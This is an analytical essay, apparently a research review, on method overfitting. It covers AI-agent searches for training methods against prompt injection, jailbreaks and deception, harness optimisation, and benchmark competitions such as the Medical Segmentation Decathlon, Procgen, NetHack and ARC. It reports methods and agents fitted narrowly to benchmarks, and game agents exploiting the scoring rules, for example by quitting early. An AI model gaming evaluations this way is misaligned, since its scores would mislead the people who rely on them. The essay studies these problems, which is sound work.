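| The only benchmark optimised | Gap closed on it | Effect on benchmarks the agents had not optimised |
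|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 70.9% | −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap closed |
| HarmBench (jailbreaks) | 69.3% | Average change within 0.03 of zero |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreaks) | 24.2% | Average change within 0.03 of zero |
| StrongREJECT (jailbreaks) | 79.2% | Average change within 0.03 of zero |

The prompt-injection result comes from one team. The jailbreak experiment was larger, with eight agents per benchmark and 453 trained methods. For that experiment, the middle column gives the median agent's best result, and the last column describes each team's winner. In every team, one of the three other scores rose and two fell, which the averages near zero don't show.

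These large gains on one benchmark, with almost none on related benchmarks, are the clearest evidence so far that automated search produces customised methods when it has a single target. The agents were the same kind as in the main study and worked on the same failures, so their ability is unlikely to explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't show how many benchmarks are enough, or separate the effect of the number of benchmarks from that of the geometric mean, which prevents a method from neglecting any of them. Chen and colleagues add that how well methods generalise depends on which benchmark the agents optimise, that this effect is hard to predict, and recommend using as many benchmarks as possible.

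Even with several benchmarks, the last part of the search may add little. For two failures, the team picked methods from different points in the ranking and audited each with Petri, which scores misbehaviour from 1 to 10.

| Position on the optimised benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
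| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking did about as well in the audits as the winners. The upper half of the ranking may therefore reflect skill at the benchmarks more than better behaviour. For prompt injection, the results may be similar simply because a score of 2.5 leaves little room for improvement. Deception had plenty of room for improvement, but the audit covered only four methods for each failure, and Chen and colleagues present the pattern as an open question.

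### Why did the August methods carry over better?

The two studies differ in at least five ways that could matter.

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Agents optimised | One chat dataset | Three to five benchmarks per failure |
| Agents submitted | Predictions for the test questions, without limit | A trained model, after a check of the code |
| Model running the agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
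| New problems | Maths, code and a production model | New benchmarks for the same failure, simulated conversations and larger open models |
| Standard of success | Share of the gap recovered | Better than the untrained model |

Researchers have directly tested only the first difference, and the result supports it as a cause. The code check and the ban on seeing test questions probably helped too, by blocking ways to fit the test data. To find out how much, someone would have to repeat the August search without them. Nobody has repeated the April search with several datasets either, although Wen and colleagues recommended it.

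The last two differences make the August results look better without making the methods any more general. Moving from one sycophancy benchmark to another is a smaller change than moving from chat to code. The August standard is also easier to meet. If the April standard had been any improvement over the weak teacher, that study's best method would have passed on both maths and code, because any PGR above zero is an improvement. The two studies' results therefore differ less than their headlines suggest, though the second-best April method would still have failed on code.

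The August study also includes a success on a production-scale model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents searched on the large model itself and used Petri as their score. The result shows that such a search can work at that scale, but it doesn't resolve the April failure, because the agents didn't have to transfer a method from small models to large ones.

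### Automatic search for harnesses and prompts

Developers now use similar searches to improve an agent's harness. A program runs the agent, reads the record of its failures, rewrites the prompts or code, and keeps the versions that score well.

An early example is the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent that modifies its own code. Its success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks from the Polyglot coding benchmark that guided its search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was about a third smaller on this larger sample of the same kind of task.

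Other searches have produced gains that held up on new tasks of the same kind. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose prompts using 24 validation tasks and tested them on 500 others. The new prompts did better on 287 tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66. But *TextReg* (2026) warns of a form of method overfitting in which an optimised prompt can keep working on new examples from its original source while getting worse on related tasks, often as it accumulates narrow instructions.

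In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work often searched for harnesses and reported results on the same tasks. They split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. Across three models, the average score on the final test was 63.2% both before and after the search.

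Wang and colleagues attribute this to severe overfitting, which I think goes too far. When they searched and tested on all 89 tasks, the average success rate on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain to lose. A stronger criticism of the search is that a simpler approach did better. Making five attempts with the original harness and keeping one that passed the task's tests gave 82.0%, compared with 79.0% for the best of five attempts during the harness search. Most of the benefit of the search seems to have come from trying each task several times.

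They did find large gains when they let an agent adapt its harness to each game in ARC-AGI-3 as it played, with Claude Opus 4.8's average score rising from 43.3 to 77.5. This is also customisation, but Whiteson and colleagues would call it fitting rather than overfitting, because it happens during the test and the agent only needs to do well at the game it is playing.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used an earlier version of Terminal-Bench and introduced new tasks after a first round of optimisation. GEPA, a program that improves prompts by analysing failed attempts, made strong gains in the first round, but its changes helped only a little on the new tasks or made performance worse.

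The most encouraging results come from searches that covered several datasets. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code write harnesses for classifying text, giving it the code, scores and logs of every earlier attempt. The search used three datasets, which involved predicting criminal charges, diseases and chemical ingredients. The chosen harness beat the best hand-designed one by 7.7 points on those datasets. On nine datasets not used in the search, its lead was smaller, at 2.9 points (73.1% against 70.2%), and it had the best or joint best score on six.

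The same paper reports a harness that retrieves solved examples to help models with olympiad maths. Lee and colleagues chose it using one model, and it improved the scores of that model and four others by an average of 4.7 points. But a standard keyword search gained 3.4 points, so most of the benefit came from retrieving examples at all. For Terminal-Bench, they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so their score of 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6 is not evidence that the harness generalises.

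Lee and colleagues argue that overfitting is easier to spot in code than in a neural network's weights, because a reader can see a hard-coded list of answers. This is true of such crude cases, but reading the code helps less in spotting a setting or a general-looking instruction that was kept only because it suited the benchmark.

A harness found by searching on one benchmark can also work on others. In *Evo²* (2026), a harness evolved on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench solved 43.0% of issues on SWE-bench Verified. One evolved on SWE-bench Verified itself solved 48.3%, but a rival search method that also used that benchmark reached only 41.0%. In *MemoHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested harnesses from three benchmarks on six others each. They describe the transfer as positive but selective, and the evidence is thin. For example, the Terminal-Bench harness made its largest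 gain on SWE-bench Pro, from 0.706 to 0.765, which would match a rise from 12 to 13 correct answers out of 17.

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sorts the changes a search makes to a harness into general ones and ones specific to the current benchmark. On a new benchmark, it loads only the general changes. The paper compares this program with the search method from *Meta-Harness* on two benchmarks for writing secure code, SecRepoBench and BaxBench. The table shows how often the agent's code both worked and resisted attack.

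| Searched on | Tested on | Original harness | Meta-Harness | Harmony Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench | BaxBench | 42.9% | 39.3% | 57.1% |
| BaxBench | SecRepoBench | 46.7% | 36.7% | 70.0% |

Whichever of the two benchmarks Meta-Harness searched on, it made the agent worse on the other. This doesn't contradict its success on nine new classification datasets, because it had searched on three datasets there and only one here. The tests were also small, with about 30 tasks each, so the drop on BaxBench is equivalent to a single task.

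Harmony Harness improved on the original by 14.2 and 23.3 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Yu and colleagues credit separating general changes from specific ones, but their program also optimises security and correctness as separate goals and assembles a different harness for each task. They measured what the separation and the per-task assembly each added, but only on the benchmark used for the search. To show that the separation is responsible for the gains, they would have to load the specific changes on the new benchmark as well and see whether the gains disappear.

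## Does testing on hidden problem families keep methods general?

Designers can customise a method only to problems they know something about, whether from reading the problems or from watching scores change, so evaluators can limit customisation by limiting what designers learn. Whiteson and colleagues proposed three test designs for this in 2011, and several competitions have hidden whole problem families from their entrants. In the best-documented case, the winner later did well on dozens of other problems, but nobody has measured how much hiding the families contributed to this.

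### The open, secret and meta-generalised designs

All three designs replace the single test environment with a *generalised environment*, written G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩. Θ is a set of environments, and μ gives the probability of drawing each one. Each trial uses a newly drawn environment, and the evaluator combines the scores. In a helicopter task from early reinforcement learning competitions, for example, each trial had a different, unknown wind velocity, so a program had to adapt while flying.

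In the *open* design, G is public. The designer can draw as many environments from G as she likes and try any number of variants in each. She then submits one agent, and the evaluator runs it in fresh environments drawn from G. For the flight-booking agent, G could be a public program that generates airline websites with random layouts. Hard-coding page addresses into the agent would be useless, because the test sites don't exist until the test begins.

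The designer can still learn patterns specific to the generator. Suppose the generator always puts the departure date above the return date, but some real airline sites don't. An agent that relies on this order will do well on every generated site and fail on some real ones. Whiteson and colleagues call this *uncertainty overfitting*. The evaluator doesn't know the target distribution exactly, and the designer fits the agent to the evaluator's approximation of it.

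The *secret* design hides G from the designer, who receives a fixed set of tuning environments, say ten real airline websites. The evaluator then tests the agent on other environments from the same source, so an agent that relies on a quirk the ten sites happen to share may fail. Nobody has to define G formally if someone can collect enough sample environments.

The drawback is that designers can't run the test themselves. A neutral third party that everyone trusts has to keep the environments hidden. Whiteson and colleagues think this is feasible for a competition that tests all entries at about the same time, but probably infeasible for comparing methods over the years, because the environments would have to stay hidden throughout.

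The *meta-generalised* design is meant to give the same protection without secrecy by varying the distribution itself. The evaluator has a public collection, H = ⟨Γ, τ⟩, where Γ is a set of generalised environments and τ gives their probabilities. In each round, the evaluator draws one generalised environment, G, from H and then tests the agent in a series of environments drawn from G. One round might use only budget airlines' sites and another only sites built for mobile phones. The agent can learn from the early sites in a round what the later ones will be like, so the two-step draw isn't equivalent to drawing every site from one larger pool.

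Someone still has to define H, and the test needs many more trials. If a reliable score for one G takes 100 environments, then 50 rounds take 5,000.

| Design | What the designer can use for tuning | Protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Unlimited draws from G | Data and environment overfitting | Methods can be fitted to a G that differs from the target |
| Secret | A fixed sample of environments | These and uncertainty overfitting | A trusted third party, and a test that works only once |
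| Meta-generalised | Unlimited draws from H | These and uncertainty overfitting | Defining H, and many more trials |

Whiteson and colleagues tried the open design on the program that spreads its memory over the range of values it observes. They varied Mountain Car and two other standard tasks so that this range differed greatly between environments. The adaptive program clearly beat a version with one fixed range wide enough for every environment, and roughly matched a version that was given the correct range each time. They admit that they built the environments to favour adaptation, so the experiment shows that such a test can reward a kind of generality that a single environment can't, but it doesn't show how often this matters in practice.

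Testing on several environments means combining scores that are on different scales. Mountain Car's penalty of one point per step could just as well be 1,000, and the task would then dominate any average. Whiteson and colleagues suggest counting how often one method beats another in the same environment. When they mixed their three tasks, the agent with the best average score was significantly worse by this count than another agent. Competitions that hide whole families also have to choose how to combine scores, and that choice can determine how much the hidden families affect the result.

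### Seven known tasks and three hidden ones

The 2018 Medical Segmentation Decathlon is the best-documented competition of this kind. Segmentation means marking which parts of a scan belong to an organ or tumour. *The Medical Segmentation Decathlon* (Antonelli, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) explains that researchers had usually developed a different algorithm for each segmentation task. The organisers wanted to find a single algorithm that could learn any of these tasks from training data without human help.

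Entrants first received data for seven tasks: brain, heart, hippocampus, liver, lung, pancreas and prostate. They could submit results once a day and saw only their average performance. Teams that completed this phase then received training data for three more tasks: colon cancer, liver blood vessels and spleen. They had to train their existing algorithm on the new data without changing its design or settings, and could submit only once. Because this produced new trained models, the second phase tested the method.

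Of 180 registered teams, 19 completed both phases. The table shows six of them with their median Dice scores. A Dice score is 1 if a marked region matches the expert's exactly and 0 if the two don't overlap. The ranks come from statistical comparisons on each task, not from these medians.

| Team | Rank on known tasks | Dice | Rank on hidden tasks | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.71 |
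| K.A.V.athlon | 2 | 0.77 | 3 | 0.67 |
| NVDLMED | 3 | 0.78 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Lupin | 4 | 0.75 | 10 | 0.57 |
| LS Wang's Group | 6 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.64 |
| BCVuniandes | 12 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.10 |

Scores may have fallen because the hidden tasks were harder, so the differences between the falls are better evidence of overfitting than any single fall. nnU-Net's score fell by 0.08 and Lupin's by 0.18, although the two had been only 0.04 apart on the known tasks. BCVuniandes's score fell by 0.60, which could reflect a technical failure or a customised method.

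nnU-Net analyses the training data for each task and sets up its own processing steps and network accordingly. It also trains several networks and uses cross-validation, which means testing on parts of the training data held back in turn, to choose the best combination. The designers had built a procedure for customising, so they didn't need to know the hidden tasks.

Antonelli and colleagues conclude that there was little methodological overfitting, because no team in the top eight moved by more than two places. This is true of the top eight on the hidden tasks, but Lupin, which was in the top eight on the known tasks, fell six places. Choosing the teams by their hidden results leaves out the ones that fell furthest. Across all 19 teams, the rank correlation between the two phases is still about 0.85, so results on the known tasks predicted results on the hidden tasks well.

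The hidden tasks were also quite similar to some of the known ones. All three used CT scans, taken at the same stage after a contrast injection as those in the known liver and pancreas tasks. One included liver tumours, which entrants had already worked on. Four of the seven known tasks used MRI, but no hidden task did. The competition therefore gives good evidence about how methods handle new organs in familiar kinds of scan, but less about how they handle new kinds of scan.

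nnU-Net's results in the two years after the competition are stronger evidence. It entered 53 more segmentation tasks, sometimes with minor modifications, and won 33 of them. These tasks came from many organisers who had no part in choosing the Decathlon's three hidden tasks.

### Hiding the problem from the program

The 2011 Cross-domain Heuristic Search Challenge (CHeSC) tested programs on six problem families. The organisers hid two of the families from the programs' designers and did not identify any of the six to the programs. In *The Cross-domain Heuristic Search Challenge*, Burke, Gendreau and colleagues describe the software that kept the problem separate from the solver. The organisers supplied a set of moves for each type of problem, such as shifting an item to another bin. An entrant's program, called a *hyper-heuristic*, chose which move to use next. The software gave it the number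 of available moves and whether the last one had improved the solution, but did not identify the problem as, for example, bin packing.

This barrier prevents many kinds of customisation. A program can't use a rule about large items if it has no access to the items. But designers could still tune their programs' settings on the four problem families they knew: packing bins, satisfying logical constraints, and two kinds of scheduling. The hidden families were the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and vehicle routing. The organisers' own research groups could not enter.

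The scoring copied Formula 1 racing, with 10 points for the best result on a problem and fewer for each of the next seven. According to CHeSC's *The Results*, AdapHH won with 181 of 300 possible points, and the next two entries scored 134 and 131.5. The known families offered 200 points, more than the winner's score, so the total alone could not rule out a complete failure on the hidden families. The organisers also published the points per family as bar charts.

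In *An Intelligent Hyper-heuristic Framework for CHeSC 2011*, Mısır, Verbeeck and colleagues explain how AdapHH adapts during a run. It ranks the moves by how much they have improved the solution for the time they took, and temporarily stops using those that rank below average. With n moves, this pause initially lasts √(2n) phases, or about four for ten moves. This rule depends only on the number of moves, so it applies to any problem. The length of a phase, however, depends on a preset factor of 500. Designers could fit a general method to known families by adjusting settings like this, as Gent warned, but they have no chance to adjust them for a hidden family.

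### Four hidden games

In the 2020 Procgen competition, entrants submitted code for a learning algorithm, which the organisers used to train an agent from scratch on each game. The competition used the 16 games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which create new levels automatically, and four new games that entrants never saw. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021) report in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* that submissions could not include trained models, so nobody could submit an agent already trained on a known game.

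The winner of both final rankings was TRI, a team from Toyota Research Institute. Scores run from about 0 to 1.

| Final ranking | Levels available for training | TRI | Second place | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample efficiency | Unlimited | 0.768 | 0.734 | 0.370 |
| Generalisation | 200 per game | 0.608 | 0.529 | 0.200 |

"Generalisation" here means playing 1,000 random levels after training on 200 levels of the same game. Only the hidden games test whether the designers customised the algorithm to the public ones, but the published scores average over all 20 games.

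An organiser can hide whole problem families and still reward customisation to the known ones if the hidden families carry too little weight. In the first two rounds of the competition, hidden games counted for half the score. In the final, every game counted equally, so the four hidden ones made up only a fifth. Suppose one algorithm scores 0.1 more than another on public games but 0.3 less on hidden ones. It would lose by 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10 with the earlier weights, but win by 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.02 in the final.

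The final used the same hidden games as the second round. A team that received scores between submissions could have learned which variants of its method suited those games without ever seeing the games. The Decathlon avoided this by allowing only one submission for its hidden tasks.

Some entries may also have exploited features that all 20 games share. TRI's settings include a small penalty for doing nothing, which helps only in games where standing still is rarely useful. If that is true of Procgen games in general, the penalty would help in the hidden games too. This counts as overfitting if the goal is to improve reinforcement learning as a whole, rather than performance on this style of game.

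Running such a competition is expensive. The organisers used a sponsor's computing resources to evaluate 4,805 submissions, which produced more than 172,000 trained models. A benchmark that only scores a file of answers costs far less to run.

### NetHack and the hand-written bots

The 2021 NetHack Challenge used one game that everybody knew. NetHack is a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, where players who die start again in a new dungeon. Entrants could train a learning system or write a *symbolic bot*, which follows hand-written rules. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that symbolic bots took the top three places. The best one had nearly three times the median score of the best entry in the neural-network track.

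The winning bot, AutoAscend, has a lot of knowledge about NetHack built in. For example, it eats safe, fresh corpses until it is full, falls back on stored rations when hungry, and prays when it is about to faint, but at most once every 500 turns. Testing on new dungeons doesn't reveal how much the bot relies on this knowledge, because the rules of the game are the same in every dungeon. The test resembles what Whiteson and colleagues call the open design, in which entrants face fresh draws from a distribution they already know.

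This result was fair, because the organisers invited hand-coded bots and wanted a program that could win NetHack. If NetHack is the whole target, building in knowledge of it isn't overfitting. The comparison was also useful to people who work on learning systems. Hambro and colleagues attribute the gap to the bots' explicit strategies and their use of connections between distant events in the game, both of which learning systems struggled to acquire.

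The result does not show that AutoAscend's approach is a better general method, because AutoAscend would have to be rewritten for another game, whereas a learning algorithm could at least be retrained. Even on NetHack, AutoAscend's median score of 5,300 was only just above beginner level, and no entry came close to winning the game.

Separate tracks let the organisers reward progress in learning systems even though hand-written bots won overall. The best neural entry improved on the 2020 baseline almost fivefold, which an overall ranking alone would have obscured. But the tracks sorted entries by whether they used a neural network, not by how much they relied on knowledge of NetHack. RAPH, which won the neural track, used a neural network for fighting and hand-written rules for most other skills and for deciding when to use each one. Only testing on a second, hidden game could show which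 learning systems depend less on knowledge of NetHack.

Entrants also adapted to the scoring. Performance depended heavily on the randomly assigned character, and entries were ranked by median score, so it was worthwhile to improve play with the weaker characters. Some agents avoided dangerous monsters by staying near the top of the dungeon, where they often starved. Others ended a game once they reached a certain score, to avoid using up the time limit. These tactics raise the median without bringing an agent closer to winning.

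Too little training did not fully explain the bots' lead. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, used AutoAscend to generate examples of play for neural networks to imitate. Together with changes to the network and training, this raised the median score over earlier fully neural agents by 127% for agents that learned from stored games, and by 25% for those that also learned through play. Making the networks larger did not close the gap with the best bots. The improved agents also depended on hand-written knowledge, because they learned from AutoAscend's games.

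### Rules against storing answers

CASC, a yearly competition for programs that prove theorems automatically, relies on rules more than on secrecy. It takes its problems from TPTP, a mostly public library, so a developer could store proofs or record which search strategy solves each problem.

The rules forbid storing information about individual problems or their solutions, or using such information to choose strategies. A developer may tune a prover with machine learning, but the result must be general enough not to specialise in individual problems, and the entrant must describe the tuning. A prover may still choose a strategy from general features of a problem, such as whether it contains equations.

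To enforce this, the organisers include problems from a new version of the library that entrants have not seen, and remove comments that would identify a problem. In many editions they have also shuffled the order of the formulas, so that a program can't easily recognise a problem it has stored. A panel can disqualify any prover it judges to be built for particular problems.

As with harness code, stored answers are easier to spot than settings that merely suit the benchmark. CASC's rules are mainly meant to prevent customisation to individual problems. They allow customisation to the types of problem in the library, and testing on hidden problem families would check for that kind of customisation.

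### How much does the hiding contribute?

None of these competitions had a comparison group that worked without hidden families, so we can't tell whether hiding them made the winning methods more general. In the Decathlon, the variety of tasks may account for most of the generality, because an algorithm that had to handle seven different tasks without manual adjustment could hardly be customised to one of them. Antonelli and colleagues conclude that consistent results across many tasks are a good sign that a method will generalise. The correlation of 0.85 between the two phases supports this.

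The hidden phase may still have been necessary despite that correlation. Entrants knew from the start that it was coming, so tuning too closely to the seven known tasks would have been a poor strategy. Without the hidden phase, more of them might have done what Lupin or BCVuniandes possibly did. To separate the two effects, an organiser could give two groups of teams the same known tasks, tell only one group that hidden tasks will decide the ranking, and test both on the hidden tasks. Anthropic's August 2026 study made a related comparison with AI researchers, but it varied the number of benchmarks, not whether they were hidden.

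A small number of hidden families also leaves a lot to chance. In the earlier invented example, the family-specific differences between methods had four times the variance of the general ones. If a test averages k hidden families, the share of the variance in the scores that reflects general ability is

1 / (1 + 4/k).

| Hidden families | Share due to general ability |
|---|---|
| 2, as in CHeSC | 33% |
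| 3, as in the Decathlon | 43% |
| 4, as in Procgen | 50% |
| 36 | 90% |

The real variances are unknown and could be much more favourable, but the example shows why a hidden test can rank the wrong method first even when no method was tuned to it. The Decathlon's organisers repeatedly resampled the test scans and found their ranking stable. This checks whether the ranking depends on which scans were used, but not whether it depends on which three tasks were chosen.

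The organisers' tastes also limit how well hidden families test generality. The people who chose the known families usually choose the hidden ones too, from the data and software they have. All of Procgen's hidden games and all of CHeSC's hidden problems had to work with an existing interface. Entrants who can guess the organisers' likely choices face less uncertainty than the secrecy suggests.

The interface alone can steer research, even when problem families are hidden. CHeSC hid problem families but supplied a fixed set of moves for each problem, and most later research concentrated on better ways of choosing between those moves, the part of the method that the benchmark left open. Sobotka, Kletzander and colleagues (2025), in *Key Principles in Cross-Domain Hyper-Heuristic Performance*, changed the moves instead and chose between them at random. They rejected results that were much worse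 than the best solution so far, repeated each move for about a millisecond, and offered some moves in several strengths. These changes raised the random method's CHeSC score from 1 point to 154, enough for second place in 2011.

### When the hidden families become public

CHeSC's organisers released the hidden families on 5 August 2011, after submissions had closed on 15 June. They now offer the results as a "benchmark of generality" with which anyone can compare a new method. But anyone can also tune a method on all six families first, so since 2011 the benchmark has measured performance on known problems, although its name still suggests a test on hidden ones.

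In a rare later check, Sobotka and colleagues tested leading hyper-heuristics on three practical problems outside CHeSC: collecting and delivering freight, designing work shifts and scheduling bus drivers. The table shows the results for their random method, with its improved moves, and for six existing methods. Points are comparable only within a column.

| Method | CHeSC problems | Practical problems |
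|---|---|---|
| TSILS | 220 | 388 |
| LGIHH | 210 | 353 |
| FSILS | 193 | 445 |
| EAILS | 187 | 395 |
| Random choice with improved moves | 154 | 446 |
| MC with doubled moves | 137 | 244 |
| LUBY with doubled moves | 82 | 218 |

The four methods that led on CHeSC also beat the two weakest methods on the new practical problems, so years of work on public families produced useful general methods. But the two best methods on CHeSC came last of the four on the practical problems. The random method, which was well behind all four on CHeSC, came first, though its lead over FSILS and TSILS was not statistically significant.

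One change to FSILS shows overfitting in the strict sense. Sobotka and colleagues tried three sets of move strengths and kept the one that scored best on CHeSC. It raised the score from 193 to 203, a gain small enough to be due to chance. On the practical problems, the modified version scored 278, while the original scored 466 in the same comparison.

These problems were new to the older methods, but Sobotka and colleagues could see them and adjusted one setting of their own methods to suit them. Moves took longer on the practical problems, so they let each move repeat for 10 milliseconds. The adjustment was modest and had a clear reason, but the Decathlon's rules would not have allowed it.

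The Decathlon's three hidden tasks became public in the same way. After 2018, the organisers opened a leaderboard for all ten tasks, with up to 15 submissions per team. *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) states that nnU-Net's developers refined the method using all ten tasks and then took first place again. The second win is weaker evidence of generality than the first, because the three tasks were no longer hidden.

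Scores on the hardest tasks rose a good deal. In 2018, the typical team scored 0.16 on colon cancer. On the later leaderboard, the typical score on the worst of the ten tasks was 0.47. Antonelli and colleagues link the improvement to teams now being able to tune on all ten tasks. Some of it may be real progress in segmentation, but the leaderboard scores don't show how much. Researchers still use the collection as a standard test, for example in *Auto-nnU-Net* (2025), which tunes nnU-Net automatically.

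The AutoML Benchmark, which compares tools that choose and tune learning methods automatically, has the same problem. It acknowledges that its datasets are no longer unseen once published. An organiser can collect new families for each edition, but this makes it hard to compare scores between years. An organiser can instead keep one set private for a long time, as ARC does with some of its puzzles.

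Secrecy can also fail while a competition is still running. Some Decathlon entrants created several accounts to test their methods more often than the rules allowed. The organisers noticed the similar results and disqualified these entrants. They couldn't afford to run entrants' software themselves in 2018, but they now recommend that entrants submit it for the organisers to run, as Procgen required. This also prevents people from correcting the results by hand.

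### General winners and specialists

A method can win across many tasks without being the best at each. nnU-Net ranked between first and fourth on the individual regions of the Decathlon's known tasks. It also failed to win 20 of its 53 later competitions, although it came first or second in at least three quarters of all 53. A hospital that needs only one kind of segmentation may therefore do better with a method specialised for it.

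In practice, many specialised methods are built on the general method nnU-Net. In a 2020 competition on lung damage from COVID-19, nine of the top ten teams built on it. In *TriALS* (2026), a competition on finding liver lesions in CT scans, most teams started from nnU-Net, including the winner. The winner trained its model on 86 public datasets, then added a step that crops each scan to the liver. On one type of scan, it came first at all three test centres without adapting to any of them. The cropping step is customised to the liver, which is appropriate because the liver is the competition's stated target. The published ranking doesn't show how much the broad training and the cropping each contributed to the win.

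Automation can also reduce the conflict between generality and specialisation. By April 2021, three methods had overtaken nnU-Net's 2018 results on the open Decathlon leaderboard. The top one automatically searched for a different network design for each task, which used more computing power. Each network is specialised, but the search procedure is general if it also finds good networks for tasks its designers have not seen. The leaderboard could not test this, because all ten tasks were already public.

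## What has ARC shown about keeping purpose-built solvers out?

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is the longest-running attempt to reward general ability over engineering for the test. François Chollet introduced it in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2024, now runs its third version. Private test tasks have kept out solvers that store answers, but not solvers built for the kind of puzzle ARC uses. In 2026 the foundation tried to exclude these purpose-built solvers from its official scores by banning harnesses (the code and tools around a model). It relaxed the rule after critics showed that the official set-up also held back general models.

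### What an ARC task tests

In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grids contain blue outlines, and the second grids show the same outlines with the closed ones filled in yellow. The solver would have to notice that an outline with a gap stays empty.

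ARC tasks require no language or factual knowledge, only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and containment. People find them easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and between them solved every one, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Chollet gave each ARC task its own rule to measure developer-aware generalisation, which is the ability to handle problems that are new to both the system and its developer. A program written to fill outlines in one task therefore doesn't help with the next. If this works as intended, every private task is a small hidden problem family. But a developer who has never seen a private task still knows that it will use small grids, ten colours and rules about shapes, and can build a solver for tasks of that kind.

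### What won from 2020 to 2025

The competitions rewarded such solvers from the start. The table uses figures from the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

| Year | Benchmark | Winning technique | Score on private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Search over hand-made operations | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Test-time training | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Synthetic data and test-time training | 24% |

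The 2020 winner combined operations from a hand-written library until it found a sequence that reproduced the examples. Such a library would typically include operations like "rotate the grid" or "keep the largest object". With 100 operations, there are a million (100³) three-step programs and 100 million four-step ones, and a computer can try a great many of them. The designer's knowledge of ARC is in the library, because a search can only find rules that its operations can express. Solvers of this type dominated for the next three years.

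In test-time training, the program trains its neural network a little further on the examples of the task it is about to solve. Each task has only a few example grids, so teams make altered copies to train on. The ARChitects, a team that entered in both 2024 and 2025, used alterations designed specifically for ARC. In 2025 the NVARC team also trained on generated puzzles. It scored 24.03% with a fine-tuned four-billion-parameter model, which NVIDIA says outperformed far larger and more expensive models. The winning score was lower in 2025 because the benchmark was harder. A typical ARC-AGI-2 task takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

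Some of these ideas have proved useful outside ARC, though the evidence is uneven. A library of grid operations is of little use elsewhere, but searching for short programs that explain data is a general technique. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a search program without neural networks that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks for $0.000035 each. A second version of the program rediscovers differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements. This is modest evidence that the method is general, since the equations were already known and Case and Danger adapted the program themselves to find them.

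*ARC-AGI-3* calls test-time training a breakthrough but gives no example of its success outside ARC. The method behind synthetic data seems more general, because a developer can generate problems and train on the correct answers in any field where a program can check them, such as coding. The resulting model may still be specialised, like the networks that nnU-Net produced for each medical imaging task.

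The most useful idea of the period, having models reason at length before answering, came from OpenAI's o1 and o3 rather than from the competitions. o3 made a breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1, where models without this kind of reasoning still do poorly. The foundation counts this as a success for the benchmark, saying no other benchmark at the time pinpointed the advance. On this account, ARC was better at detecting a general improvement than at getting competitors to produce one.

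### Why private tasks stopped being enough

The first two versions of ARC guarded against memorised answers by scoring on private tasks and making all tasks different from one another and from puzzles on the web. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a way round both defences that doesn't require seeing a private task. A developer has a model create and solve new tasks in the same style, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats. After millions of tasks, the model has trained on tasks similar to many of the private ones.

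Training on practice tasks worked less well with earlier models, which could only handle tasks very close to their training data. Reasoning models can adapt somewhat further, so their practice tasks don't have to match the private ones as closely. The method also depends on the public and private tasks being alike. If they are, developers can use the public tasks to build their own task generator. A test with secret problems then becomes more like Whiteson and colleagues' open design, which provides unlimited practice problems.

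The foundation believes this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the companies intended it. Its published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The model received grids of plain numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Its reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

This is good evidence that the model had trained on material about ARC and recognised the format. It is much weaker evidence of training on generated look-alikes, because the model could have learned the format from the public tasks and the many discussions of them on the web. It also doesn't show how much familiarity raised the score. Giving the model the same tasks in an unfamiliar format, with different symbols for the colours, would help measure that.

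### Games unlike the public ones

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and a click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

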